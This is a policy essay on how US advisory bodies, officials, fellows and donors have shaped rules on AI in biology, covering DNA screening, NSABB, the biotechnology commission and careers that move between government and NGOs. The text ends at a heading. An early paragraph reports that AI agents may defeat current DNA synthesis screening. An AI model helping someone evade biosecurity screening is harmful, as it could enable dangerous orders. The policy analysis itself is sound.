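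The argument is stronger if screening is likely to weaken, and supporters of screening have some evidence that it might. Monrad and colleagues reported in November that screening gene-length orders is no longer enough by itself, because new techniques can assemble genomes from very short pieces of DNA. They added that AI agents may defeat many current screening procedures unless suppliers update them. They are funding work on both problems and remain optimistic. Still, a policy that relies on DNA suppliers to stop harmful uses of AI models is less secure if the models also help people evade screening.

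Specialists outside the AI companies have raised similar doubts about the November policy. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese summary of a *Science* news report, reports the reactions of three. Esvelt welcomed the policy but noted that someone could order many pieces shorter than 50 nucleotides from different suppliers and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who did not sign the letter, pointed out that there are many ways to alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch, and that the policy does not cover benchtop machines already in laboratories. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back but do not have to. She also wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness. Endy called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get the funds to do so much work so quickly.

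The signatories partly answered this objection in the letter itself. They described screening as one of the best understood and least disruptive measures available, and said scientists and governments had supported it for decades before the current models existed. On this account, the letter does not detract from the debate about models, because people on every side of that debate can support it. Brooks made the point in practical terms when he called the issue "important and tractable". The suppliers were not reluctant targets either, since several of their executives signed the letter.

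Other requests by the same people support this reply. Anthropic proposed compulsory testing of frontier models in the same month. The Johns Hopkins center had asked for rules on biological models before its director signed and has not withdrawn the request. These signatories wanted screening in addition to rules on models. The letter does not show whether the other AI executives also wanted both or would have preferred screening alone.

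The dates also suggest that the letter did not divert the government. Since January 2025, federal policy had already concentrated on DNA purchases and laboratory work and left the building of biological models largely alone. After quoting the letter about DNA orders, Ossoff turned to AI, asking Kratsios whether its use in biology should itself be regulated and whether the country needed a new agency with legal authority over AI.

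## What have advisory bodies contributed, and who sat on them?

Members of an advisory body have less freedom than the signatories of the June letter, who chose what to request and when. The government picks the members and usually sets the question, but officials have at least asked for their advice. Three bodies had the best opportunity to advise on AI and biology: the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), and the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology (NSCEB), which Senator Todd Young chairs.

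### How a federal advisory committee works

The Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 governs most committees of outsiders that advise the President or a federal agency. About 1,000 of these committees existed at the beginning of 2025, according to *Trump 2.0's Health Policy Playbook*, a report from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen. Each needs a written charter and members with fairly balanced points of view, though officials largely decide what counts as balance. Meetings are open to the public unless officials give a legal reason for closing them.

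The charter in *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), gives officials most of the control over the board. The health secretary appoints up to 25 voting members and names the chair. An NIH employee calls every meeting, approves the agenda and can end the session, so officials who no longer want the board's advice can stop calling meetings. A working group may study a subject in detail, but the full board normally has to deliberate on the group's advice before it goes to a federal official.

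The charter lists about 20 fields from which the secretary may draw members, including virology, law enforcement and export controls. The list does not include computer science or AI, but it is not exhaustive. Other boards divide their seats by sector. The National Biodefense Science Board, which was recruiting in November 2026, has 13 voting seats, including four for industry and four for academia, according to ASPR's *Apply To Become a Part of the National Biodefense Science Board (NBSB)* (2026).

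Members of both boards serve as special government employees, a category of temporary official under federal ethics law. The biodefence board's members are unpaid and must disclose financial conflicts of interest. An NSABB member with a conflict may have to withdraw from a decision. NSABB's *Meeting Minutes* (2022) show that the board's February 2022 meeting opened with conflict-of-interest disclosures.

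The government does not have to follow a committee's advice, and it can close a committee or replace its members. By Public Citizen's count, the health department ended 75 of its 273 committees in 2025. One of them succeeded a committee that NIH founded in 1974, a year before the Asilomar conference, to advise on recombinant DNA.

### PCAST: from scientists to chief executives

Frances Arnold, a protein engineer who won the Nobel Prize for evolving enzymes in the laboratory, co-chaired President Biden's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST). She and another member, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz, signed the protein designers' commitments in March 2024, and PCAST published a report on the use of AI in research the following month.

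The report's five recommendations covered sharing AI resources, opening federal data to approved researchers, supporting collaborative research, using AI responsibly and building it into scientific work. None was specifically about biosecurity, which suggests that a prominent seat is not enough to put a field's concerns before the President.

PCAST's recommendations probably reflected mainly the question it was given. Biden's October 2023 order asked it how AI could help research on major social and global problems, and assigned the work on biological weapons and DNA screening to other parts of the government. The recommendations are therefore weak evidence of what Arnold or Horvitz thought about biosecurity rules, and both could reach officials on that subject without PCAST.

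President Trump restarted the council in January 2025, with room for up to 24 members from industry, academia and government, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025). He named the first 13 in March 2026. Twelve are business leaders or investors, including Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia. The only university scientist is the physicist John Martinis, according to Taylor's *White House Announces PCAST Members* (2026). In Trump's first term, eight of the council's 15 members came from universities.

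Trump's order calls for members with "diverse perspectives and expertise", according to *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026) by AERA, an association of education researchers. The 13 appointees include no protein designer and no biosecurity specialist. Companies that build frontier AI models, or supply the chips for them, are well represented. The White House said it would appoint more members soon, so the balance could change. In the parts of their announcements that Taylor quotes, the co-chairs discussed American workers and technological leadership but not biosecurity.

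### NSABB: a question without an answer

NSABB is much closer to the subject. The government created it after a 2004 report identified seven kinds of biological research that could make weapons easier to develop, according to the National Academies' *Disseminating In Silico and Computational Biological Research* (2025). ("In silico" research takes place on a computer.)

Officials asked the board to review the rules on "dual-use research of concern", meaning life sciences research that others could readily misuse. They wanted to know whether the definition still worked as biology converged with other disciplines, and whether the separate rules on enhanced pandemic pathogens could become part of the same framework. The board replied in March 2023 with its report, *Proposed Biosecurity Oversight Framework for the Future of Science*.

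In May 2024 the White House issued a policy that combined the two sets of rules. Its guidance on computational work was voluntary, so researchers could not lose a grant for ignoring it. The guidance encouraged them to assess the risks and benefits of models that could "directly enable the design" of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new toxin (wording reproduced by the National Academies). One example was a tool that predicts which changes would help a virus escape antibodies. Academic protein designers use such tools to develop vaccines, so the guidance applied to work in their field.

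The combined policy followed the board's review, which is at most evidence that officials adopted the board's advice. They had already raised the possibility of combining the rules when they wrote the board's assignment, so they may have been inclined to do it whatever the board advised.

#### The working group on computer models

Officials then gave the board a harder assignment on computational research, biological datasets and models, including design tools. They asked it to consider how to test whether a model could help with dangerous biology, how to check users' identities, and when developers should offer controlled access instead of publishing a model openly. The board met on 21 November 2024, while AISI was still collecting letters on many of the same questions, so two parts of the government were consulting the same small field at once.

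The 12 members of the working group appear in NSABB's *Working Group on in silico Research and Computational Models Roster* (2025):

| Group | Members | Who they were |
|---|---|---|
| Academic researchers in computing | 2 | Su-In Lee (University of Washington), T. M. Murali (Virginia Tech) |
| Companies selling AI models or synthetic DNA | 0 | None |
| Biosecurity specialists | 2 | Sarah Carter (co-chair, policy consultant), Becky Mackelprang (EBRC) |
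| Others | 8 | Rachel Levinson (co-chair, Arizona State University), an ethicist, an epidemiologist, CEPI's lead on AI and four more |

Lee and Murali are the closest to academic protein designers, though both work in computer science departments. None of the 12 came from a leading protein design laboratory. The group was still far better equipped to discuss biological models than the panels at the congressional hearings. It could also have brought the field's knowledge directly into federal policy, since the board was supposed to recommend ways to reduce the risks.

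No recommendations followed. NIH still describes the group's work as current, but lists no report from the group and no board meeting since November 2024. NIH names only five voting members of the board, out of a maximum of 25. The board's charter, filed on 7 April 2024, would lapse after two years unless renewed, and NIH shows no renewal. Public Citizen does not list the board among terminated committees, and federal law requires it to exist. The board seems to have stopped working without anyone formally abolishing it.

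#### What replaced it

The July 2026 research policy replaced the 2024 policy, including its voluntary guidance, which removed the basis for the board's assignment. The new policy does not mention NSABB. It gives agencies 90 days, until 18 October, to create a single independent body that will review proposals for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research before they receive federal money. Reviewers must have no conflicts of interest and should normally finish each review within 90 days.

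Such a body can affect an individual laboratory more than NSABB did, because its recommendation bears on a particular grant. But it reviews experiments and has no general assignment to advise on AI models. The U.S. Government's list of the expertise the body needs includes microbiology, cybersecurity, ethics and law enforcement. The list omits AI and computational biology, though the body may add other fields.

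Agencies in the federal group that will monitor AI and biology can consult outsiders, but protein designers have no seats there. Designers have lost their formal role in advising on models, though they remain free to build them. They can still advise through the National Academies, where a new committee on biological threats enabled by AI was due to hold its second meeting in May 2026, according to the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

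### The biotechnology commission and the April 2024 letter

Congress created the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology in the defence act for 2022 as an independent body in the legislative branch. Four of its 12 members serve in Congress: Senators Todd Young and Alex Padilla, and Representatives Stephanie Bice and Ro Khanna, according to the Congressional Research Service's *National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology* (2025). The others come from industry, academia and government. The four legislators can introduce the commission's recommendations as bills, while members of an ordinary advisory committee depend on officials to act on their report.

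In January 2024, the commission's staff published a list of options in NSCEB's *White Paper 4* (2024). They suggested that Congress let NIST oversee an independent group to assess the risks of AI models, and they suggested guidance on publishing code that someone could use to cause harm. The commissioners contributed to the paper, but the options were not yet official recommendations.

Four organisations replied on 9 April in *Response to the NSCEB's Interim Report and AIxBio Policy Options* (Hopkins, Pannu and colleagues, 2024): the Federation of American Scientists, the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, NTI's biosecurity programme, and the Scowcroft Institute at Texas A&M University. Their letter contained the views of biosecurity specialists, and no protein design laboratory or company joined them.

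Hopkins and colleagues wanted the commission to focus on two dangers. The first was AI that makes it easier to recreate a potentially pandemic virus that is extinct or survives only in laboratories. The second was AI that helps someone create a new or enhanced biological agent that could cause a pandemic. They argued that rules limited to these dangers would not affect the vast majority of work on AI and biology.

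The letter argued that publication guidance comes too late, because by the time scientists submit a paper, they have often shared the dangerous information with collaborators, perhaps without security measures. It therefore asked the government to review risky algorithms before anyone funded or started the work. It also asked funders and developers to reconsider openly publishing design tools with particularly dangerous abilities, while acknowledging that academic scientists regard sharing as an important norm.

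A year later, the commission made 49 recommendations in *Charting the Future of Biotechnology* (NSCEB, 2025). The table compares some of the letter's main requests with the report and the closest bills.

| Request in the letter | January 2024 staff options | April 2025 report | Closest bill by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory tests of highly capable AI models for pandemic risks | An independent group to assess risks | A new body to look for emerging risks, with no stated duty on developers to test | S. 3952, on NIST standards and evaluation tools |
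| Compulsory DNA screening for all suppliers and customers | Not covered in this paper | The new body would enforce screening | S. 3741, on rules from the Commerce Department |
| Managed access to the riskiest design tools | Guidance on publishing code and on guardrails | Absent from the biosecurity recommendation | None among those the Congressional Research Service describes |
| Controls on new data that increase pandemic risk | A central office for biological data, with security protections | Biological data as a strategic resource, protected from China | The Web of Biological Data Act, with tiered access |
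| More people trained in both AI and biology | More such experts in intelligence agencies | A larger biotechnology workforce | Two House bills on the biotechnology workforce |
| International cooperation beyond the Five Eyes intelligence allies | A Five Eyes working group | Work with allies and the wider international community | S. 4491, on biotechnology diplomacy |

#### From the letter to the report

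The commission proposed a new biosecurity body, probably in the Commerce Department, that would support innovators and enforce rules. According to NSCEB's *Protect Against the Harms of Biotechnology*, it would modernise controls on dangerous pathogens, enforce DNA screening and license high-containment laboratories. It would also fund research, including work on AI tools for assessing how worrying an unfamiliar DNA sequence is.

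Screening was the most successful of the letter's requests, but the commission had been considering it before the letter arrived. Hopkins and colleagues themselves quoted the commission's December 2023 interim report, in which it planned to assess how to codify good screening practice. The commission also said in its final report that industry was united in wanting enforceable standards.

In June 2024, NSCEB staff discussed screening standards that went "beyond a self-attestation statement" (*Strengthening Gene Synthesis Security*, 2024). The specialists' letters on the AI Action Plan did not propose changing self-attestation, so the staff are a more plausible source of the call for verifiable screening in Trump's May 2025 order. But the order cites no source, and DNA suppliers could also have suggested the idea.

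The commission did not recommend compulsory model testing. The staff had proposed assessments in January, and Hopkins and colleagues tried to make them a legal duty for developers, with a federal agency auditing the results. Under the final biosecurity recommendation, the new body would test "equipment and advanced tools" in a laboratory. That might include design software, but the recommendation does not require anyone to submit a model. The letter may still have encouraged the commission to keep some form of assessment.

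The two sides disagreed about what oversight was for. The staff wanted to compare American and Chinese capabilities so that the government could avoid rules that gave up a competitive advantage. Hopkins and colleagues replied that such comparisons should not be the main basis for oversight, and that protecting the public should come first. The commission kept the emphasis on competition in its final report, arguing that unexpected pauses delay innovators and cost them money, and that the United States could not accept them while China advanced. Compulsory testing before release fits badly with that argument, even if the tests are quick.

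The report credits one of the letter's signatories, but for a different piece of work. In support of the new body, the commission cited a January 2025 Scowcroft Institute paper that proposed an independent authority for the life sciences. Few groups in this field can point to this kind of attribution in print. The same footnote cites two earlier articles by other scientists, so the institute was not the only source. The April letter had not asked for a single authority of this kind.

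The commission held more than 1,800 consultations, according to the National Law Review, so a request made by several groups could have reached it by many routes. A group's approval of the report also does not show that the group influenced it. The Federation of American Scientists endorsed the recommendations two days after publication (Federation of American Scientists' *Position on National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology Final Report* (2025)), although the letter's request for compulsory model tests had not become a requirement for developers.

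#### From the report to Congress

By the commission's own count, 35 of its recommendations had received bipartisan legislative action in at least one chamber by 1 June 2026, and 26 provisions that at least partly reflected its recommendations had become law (NSCEB (2026)). No other advisory body in this field has had nearly as much legislative success. This is partly because some commissioners sit in Congress. Young introduced the biological data bill, and Khanna sponsored both of the workforce bills in the table.

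The count is generous because it includes provisions that only partly reflect a recommendation. The Senate screening bill, S. 3741, would have the Commerce Department write the rules, as the commission had preferred. That is better evidence of the commission's influence than screening itself, which had many supporters.

The commission also counts the SCALE Biology Act among the bills that reflect its recommendations, while Drew Endy presents it as a result of his campaign for a biological measurement laboratory. Both could be right, since they may have supported each other's case, but the overlap makes his individual influence less certain. The bill would create a dedicated research programme at NIST, which is less than the separate laboratory he requested.

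Congress set up the commission for a limited time, and it is still active. Some of its influence may outlast it if the four legislators keep promoting its proposals. Compulsory tests and managed access for design tools never became part of its biosecurity recommendation, so they would not benefit from that promotion.

### Whose views does a seat carry?

Under NSABB's charter, voting members serve "in their individual capacities as subject matter experts", which is one reason not to treat the number of scientists on a committee as a measure of their field's influence. Arnold did not represent protein designers either. She could give the President her own judgement without consulting other designers, and they could not instruct or replace her.

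Samuel Curtis's survey found that designers disagreed about access limits, so a delegate representing them would have had trouble finding a common position to defend. An eminent scientist may also have several loyalties. Horvitz signed the designers' commitments, was a senior figure at a company that sells AI, and helped start that company's study of screening software. Compulsory tests would have concerned him in all three roles, and his view of them might not have matched that of a small university laboratory.

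People who build design tools have a conflict of interest when they advise on rules for those tools. A required test could delay their next paper, and a limit on downloads could reduce how many scientists use and cite their model. Financial disclosure reveals shares and consulting fees, but it is less useful for identifying these professional interests.

Lynda Stuart co-wrote the protein designers' 2024 commitments and then co-chaired the National Academies study of AI in the life sciences that Biden's order had requested. Her National Academies biography disclosed that she had co-written the commitments, so readers could take this into account, but the committee still had to judge risks and safeguards on which she had already taken a public position. Her co-chair, Michael Imperiale, later co-wrote the proposal to control the most dangerous biological data. Pairing them gave the committee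 leaders with different concerns, which is better than looking for experts who have never expressed an opinion.

Biosecurity specialists can have a similar conflict when they have already published a position. Carter had no model to protect, but she co-wrote the 2023 NTI report that Hopkins and colleagues cited when they asked for managed access to risky design tools. The NSABB group she co-chaired was then supposed to consider controlled access. If it had decided that such controls were unnecessary, it would have contradicted her published advice.

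Excluding everyone with a stake would remove most of the people who understand the tools. NSABB's charter allows a compromise, because working groups can bring in nonvoting consultants. Designers could explain what a model can do and what a test would cost, and people with less to gain or lose could make the recommendation. But the voting members would have to know enough to question the designers, and none of the five NIH lists holds a post in AI or computing.

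## Who moves between laboratories, NGOs and government?

Advisory board members can only recommend a policy, but people who take government jobs may help write it. Several officials who worked on AI and biology after 2023 came from universities or non-profits, and some have since returned there to promote the same causes from outside government.

### Routes into government

The quickest route into government is a political appointment, which lasts only as long as the administration wants. A temporary assignment suits a professor who wants to keep a laboratory. Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, a university can lend an employee to a federal agency, and the two employers agree on how to split the salary.

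Fellowships mostly attract people earlier in their careers. The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) places scientists in agencies and congressional offices. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit founded in 2022, trains people with expertise in emerging technology and helps them find one- or two-year placements, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2023). The government bodies that test AI, CAISI in the United States and the AI Security Institute in Britain, also hire specialists directly.

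| Route | Who pays | Usual length | Main ethics rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political appointment | The government | At the President's pleasure | Financial disclosure for senior posts; conflict-of-interest law; limits on lobbying afterwards |
| Secondment from a university | The university, the agency or both | Up to two years, with a possible extension to four | Most of the same law, which also covers the university's finances |
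| AAAS fellowship | Usually the host agency, or a scientific society for fellows in Congress | One year, often renewable in agencies | Rules of the host agency, the House or the Senate |
| Horizon fellowship | Horizon, with donors' money | One or two years | Rules of the host agency, the House or the Senate |
| Job at CAISI | The government | Permanent or fixed term | The same law as for other federal employees |
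| Job at the UK AI Security Institute | The government | Permanent or fixed term | Civil Service Code; approval for some later jobs |

Federal ethics rules are mainly about money. Federal employees may not work on a decision that would affect their own finances or an outside employer's. But a fellow funded by a donor can usually work on a policy the donor wants on principle, if the donor would not gain financially from it. Senior officials who leave may have to wait before lobbying their former colleagues, but they can write articles and sign open letters immediately.

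### Nine careers

The nine people below have all worked for the White House or advised it, and all have also held posts outside government.

| Person | Training | Main moves |
|---|---|---|
| Gerald Parker | Veterinary medicine | Army and federal biodefence posts, then Texas A&M, the White House and out again |
| Andrew Hebbeler | Life sciences | OSTP and the State Department, then NTI, OSTP again and CEPI |
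| Stephanie Guerra | Biology | Two science policy fellowships, then OSTP and NIST |
| Raj Panjabi | Medicine | The White House, then the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense |
| Beth Cameron | Biology | National Security Council, then NTI, the council again and Brown University |
| David Relman | Medicine | Stanford, with a period advising the White House pandemic office |
| Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall | International relations | The White House, then Harvard |
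| Joshua Hodges | No scientific training listed | National Security Council and the House Speaker's office, then the Hoover Institution |
| Michelle Holko | Genomics and bioinformatics | A White House fellowship and projects at several agencies; also Google |

Six of the nine trained in medicine, veterinary medicine or the life sciences, two came from security and foreign policy, and one is a computational biologist. None is a protein designer, though Holko comes closest. She has also advised the biotechnology commission, according to Just Security's *Michelle Holko*. But the nine are already known for biosecurity or national security work, so their careers don't rule out a designer having taken a government job. Some designers may work at research agencies such as DARPA, where programme managers often come from laboratories and stay for a few years.

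Few protein designers are likely to hold policy jobs. A laboratory head who leaves for two years, even on secondment, puts students and grants at risk. Many leading designers have also founded companies, and would have to sell their shares or stay out of decisions that affected those companies.

Younger scientists can instead enter government through fellowships, as Guerra did. After a short fellowship at the National Academies, she held an AAAS fellowship at the Department of Veterans Affairs, where she worked on subjects from opioid safety to biodefence, according to NCMBC's *Bio*. She then advised OSTP on biosecurity, and by October 2024 she was at NIST as the contact for AISI's request on biological AI models. A protein designer who had taken the same AAAS fellowship might have helped to write the request's questions.

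Academics also advise government without leaving their universities. Relman, a Stanford professor, advised the White House pandemic office at its director's invitation, on subjects including biosecurity for genomic data, according to CISAC's *David Relman appointed to serve for the Office of Pandemic Preparedness*. That subject is close to the protein designers' field, although Relman works on infectious disease.

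### Parker and the power to draft

Parker spent 36 years in public service before he joined Texas A&M, and at one point commanded the army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, according to the Scowcroft Institute of International Affairs' *Biosecurity and Pandemic Policy Center*. He chaired NSABB from 2019 to 2024, including in March 2023, when the board, which could only advise officials, recommended new rules on risky research.

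In early 2025 he became the National Security Council's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Several news outlets reported that he would run the White House pandemic office, but a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that this appointment never happened. Infectious disease experts greeted the reports with "palpable relief", according to STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025).

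That April, the Daily Caller News Foundation, a conservative news outlet, reported that Parker was steering an executive order on gain-of-function research. Its anonymous source said Parker had shut out the agencies that had long supported such research, above all the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases. Trump signed Executive Order 14292 in May, and the outlet reported that Parker had drafted and refined it.

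If this is accurate, Parker helped choose both the wording and the agencies that could object to it, which no witness or letter writer can do. But the outlet got his title wrong, relied on an unnamed source, and expected a more sweeping, legally enforceable ban on research at home and abroad. The order Trump signed works mainly through federal funding, so either the source was wrong or somebody overruled the early plan.

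The July 2026 policy required by Executive Order 14292 directs agencies to create a single independent review body, which resembles Parker's earlier advice. He recommended an independent authority for risky research when he testified to the Senate in 2024, and his institute at Texas A&M proposed one in January 2025. The provision may not have come from him, since Senator Rand Paul also wanted an independent board and Parker had left a year before the policy came out. Still, he is a more plausible source than most outside advisers because he recommended the idea and then worked on the order behind the policy.

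Parker resigned in July 2025. He then urged Congress, in a Washington Examiner opinion article, to renew the main law on pandemic preparedness, and signed the article as a former special assistant to the President. Within a few years he had sat on an advisory board, testified, held office, written for a newspaper and signed the June 2026 open letter, all on closely related subjects, which few laboratory scientists could do.

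### Contacts that outlast the job

Hebbeler handled biological and chemical threats at OSTP from 2013 to 2015 and later worked on biosecurity at NTI (NTI's *Andrew Hebbeler*). He returned to OSTP as principal assistant director for health and life sciences (the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Andrew Hebbeler, Ph.D*). He then became the first director of biosecurity at CEPI (NTI's *Diverse Voices in Global Biosecurity*), where he helped convene the protein designers' Washington workshop and co-wrote CEPI's account of it. He knew which officials handled biosecurity and what they could use, and none of the designers had that experience.

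Contacts may also help to explain the success of Drew Endy's campaign for a national biological measurement laboratory, which the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission put among its top recommendations in November 2025. Endy leads a biotechnology strategy programme at the Hoover Institution, a policy centre at Stanford. Hodges is a fellow in that programme and a member of the commission, according to the Hoover Institution's *Bio-Strategies and Leadership*. Another fellow, Mike Kuiken, is the commission's vice chair. Hoover does not say when they joined the programme, however, so they may have met Endy through his testimony and become his colleagues afterwards.

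Hodges and Kuiken also sit on Anthropic's advisory council for national security and the public sector. Through such a council, which has no equivalent at a university laboratory, a company can get advice from people who know how Congress and the White House work, including some who also help write recommendations to Congress.

Former officials also often advise each other. Sherwood-Randall was President Biden's homeland security adviser and now teaches at Harvard. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, August 2026) makes proposals on biological data, biological AI tools and DNA screening, with an appendix on legislation. At least seven of her nine core advisers had held senior federal posts, including Cameron and Eric Lander, a geneticist who ran OSTP in 2021 and early 2022. Endy was another adviser. None of the nine is known mainly for designing proteins,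 although the proposals on AI tools would affect protein designers directly.

Time in office can also change what a person asks for. In 2023, when bird flu infected a father and killed his daughter in Cambodia, Panjabi advised against alerting the President immediately because his team had agreed in advance that sustained spread between people would be the trigger for an emergency. In *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official*, Panjabi (2026) proposed similar triggers for AI, each tied to an action. For example, if somebody ordered a dangerous AI-generated sequence, the response would include watermarking and tracing tools for biological design systems. His proposal goes further than the protein designers' voluntary commitments, which he supported in 2024.

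### What leaves with the staff

By the end of Biden's term, the White House had as many as 30 people working on biological security, former officials told the Washington Post (*Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise*, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). After Trump returned, at times nobody there worked on it full time.

The pandemic office lost people fastest. Congress created it in 2022, and it grew to more than 20 experts, according to Think Global Health. The new administration inherited six of them, and all six had left by the end of June 2025. SEJ's *White House's Pandemic Preparedness Office Has A Remarkably Tiny Team* (2026) gives a lower peak of 15 employees in 2024 and a staff of two in July 2026. A former official told NOTUS that nobody could run such an office alone.

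These losses may help explain why the new DNA screening policy came out 15 months late. OSTP had to write it with the National Security Council, and Parker resigned from the council shortly before the deadline. A White House official told the Washington Post that the policy was late because the administration was strengthening a Biden-era version that was technically limited despite all the staff who had worked on it. Both explanations can be true, since a very small team takes longer to write a complicated replacement.

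When an official leaves, a protein designer who has spent a year explaining to them why computing power is a poor measure of danger has to start again with their successor. Cameron twice helped to establish the National Security Council's directorate for global health security and biodefence, because the first Trump administration had folded the original into another unit (Just Security's *Beth Cameron*). She worked at NTI in between (The Cipher Brief's *Elizabeth (Beth) E. Cameron, PhD*). A non-profit can therefore preserve some expertise until a new administration wants it, though that administration then hears from people the non-profit has employed.

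Companies can rebuild government contacts more easily than laboratories can. OpenAI invited more than 50 government experts to its headquarters in July 2025 to discuss how its systems could help with biological defence. In 2026 it briefed the White House and half a dozen agencies on biological risks, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported. Another group of experienced staff will soon disperse because the biotechnology commission's legal authority expires on 31 December 2026 (NSCEB).

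### The Rosetta Commons fellowship

In May 2024, Rosetta Commons brought Samuel Curtis, a policy researcher, into the protein designers' community, whereas most fellowships send scientists into government. He had one degree in biochemistry and molecular biology and another in global affairs. His interests included the threshold of 10²³ operations in Biden's order. He wanted to know whether computing power indicated risk and how much work the reporting duty would create.

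Curtis first learned the science by attending a training course in protein modelling at Vanderbilt University and shadowing a postdoctoral researcher in Jeffrey Gray's laboratory at Johns Hopkins. He ran discussion groups and surveys to ask designers how they would define a risky tool, working at conferences, in laboratory meetings and online. That work contributed to the designers' letter to AISI. The fellowship ended with the Responsible Biodesign Workshop, which about 40 people attended in person and about 80 others joined, presumably online.

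Curtis also worked with Gray on a biosecurity teaching module, which Johns Hopkins added to its undergraduate and graduate protein design courses. The talks he arranged for policy staff the day before the workshop are available for anyone to watch online.

The surveys and the teaching module probably mattered most. The surveys showed officials how the designers disagreed about access limits, and new classes of students could keep learning about the policy questions from the module after the fellow left. But no federal policy can yet be traced to the fellowship. Curtis had no power to draft anything, and the letter and the workshop both came just before a change of president.

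A fellow inside an agency would have had a better chance of influencing what the agency wrote, but might have had to stop speaking for the designers. Curtis could ask the designers what they thought and publish their answers, including the awkward ones.

### Do privately funded fellows give donors influence?

In October 2023, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Horizon. Open Philanthropy had in effect created Horizon and had set aside nearly $3 million for its first fellows, who worked in federal agencies, think tanks and the offices of senators writing AI bills. Open Philanthropy was especially concerned about catastrophic risks from future AI. Its money came mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic, and his wife, Cari Tuna.

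Tim Stretton, of the Project On Government Oversight, argued that fellows should not work on subjects where their funder wants particular policies. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that Congress would neglect the harm AI was already doing and adopt licensing rules that protected the largest companies. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where fellows came from.

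Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme pursued no policy goals, did not select fellows for their beliefs about AI and did not direct them to particular offices. Open Philanthropy said that it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing them. That is somewhat hard to reconcile with a 2022 document in which Open Philanthropy said it would consider candidates who shared its interest in catastrophic risks. It also promised in that document to value "ideological diversity". Senators' offices said that fellows worked under supervision and that the senators made the decisions.

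The biotechnology commission had a link to the donor through a Senate fellow, but its biosecurity recommendations only partly matched what the donor might have wanted. Senator Todd Young's office told Politico that its Horizon fellow worked mainly on Young's role in the commission. The commission later recommended enforceable DNA screening, which suits a biosecurity funder but had many other supporters. It did not recommend compulsory tests of AI models, which a donor worried about catastrophic AI would have had more reason to want.

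Open Philanthropy had provided almost all of the funding for the policy centre CSET, including grants of $55 million and $42 million. But when Steph Batalis and Vikram Venkatram of CSET wrote to AISI in 2024, they advised against limiting biological data and pointed out the drawbacks of testing models before release. This suggests that Open Philanthropy did not control CSET's conclusions, because it would probably have preferred different advice.

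Donors can influence which questions receive attention. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave the research organisation RAND more than $15 million to study AI and biosecurity. That October, RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, told an internal meeting that its analyses had "informed" a key executive action expected the following week, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. He presumably meant Biden's AI order. Matheny had worked on technology policy in the Biden White House, so he was in a position to know, but he also had reason to praise his staff's work. His remark does not show whether RAND contributed to the order's threshold for biological models. RAND told Politico that its rules prevent funders from influencing its results, but funders can still choose which subjects they pay it to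 study.

The main defence of private fellowships is that officials would otherwise know too little. Zwetsloot said that he would prefer government offices to have permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. The effects of the 2025 staff cuts support his case for permanent experts. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House then relied on a changing group of advisers that included a part-timer from RAND and a junior fellow without a security clearance. The newspaper did not name the fellow's programme. Fewer permanent staff remained to challenge a temporary adviser's mistakes or biases.

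Stretton's rule would be difficult to apply here. A donor that cares about biosecurity will usually pay for biosecurity experts, who would then have to avoid the subject the office needed them for. Skaggs's disclosure proposal is more practical, since colleagues could take a fellow's funding into account without losing the expertise. Public funding would go further, because staff would not depend on a private donor. NTI has asked Congress to give CAISI at least $8 million a year, partly to develop standards and safeguards for AI in biology.

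## How are biological AI researchers heard in international forums?

A scientist who takes a government job can influence one country's rules. International rules would reach more users, because people anywhere can download an open protein design model and DNA suppliers ship across borders. They also take longer to write, because governments have to agree. Scientists usually enter the discussion through an intermediary such as a national delegation, an academy of sciences or a non-profit.

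### The Biological Weapons Convention

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons. Most work is legal or illegal depending on its purpose. A toxin made to develop a medicine is legal, but the same toxin made for a weapon is not, whether or not AI helped design it. Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Convention's meetings since 2006, explains in CBW Events' *The Eighth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) that this principle keeps the ban relevant as science changes. But the Convention has no formal system for checking that countries comply, and no permanent body of scientists to tell them how the science has changed.

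Member states of the Biological Weapons Convention decide by consensus, so a single country can block a proposal. They make the biggest decisions at Review Conferences, held roughly every five years. Scientists have mostly contributed through occasional expert panels, as members of delegations, and through papers that governments submit. These papers are rare. Between the 2016 and 2022 Review Conferences, only 12 states and the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing countries, submitted any on science or scientific advice, according to *Strengthening science and technology under the Biological Weapons Convention* (Forman, Stevance and Popovici, 2025). A protein designer whose government isn't interested in the subject therefore has little chance of getting a proposal into the negotiations.

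#### Side events

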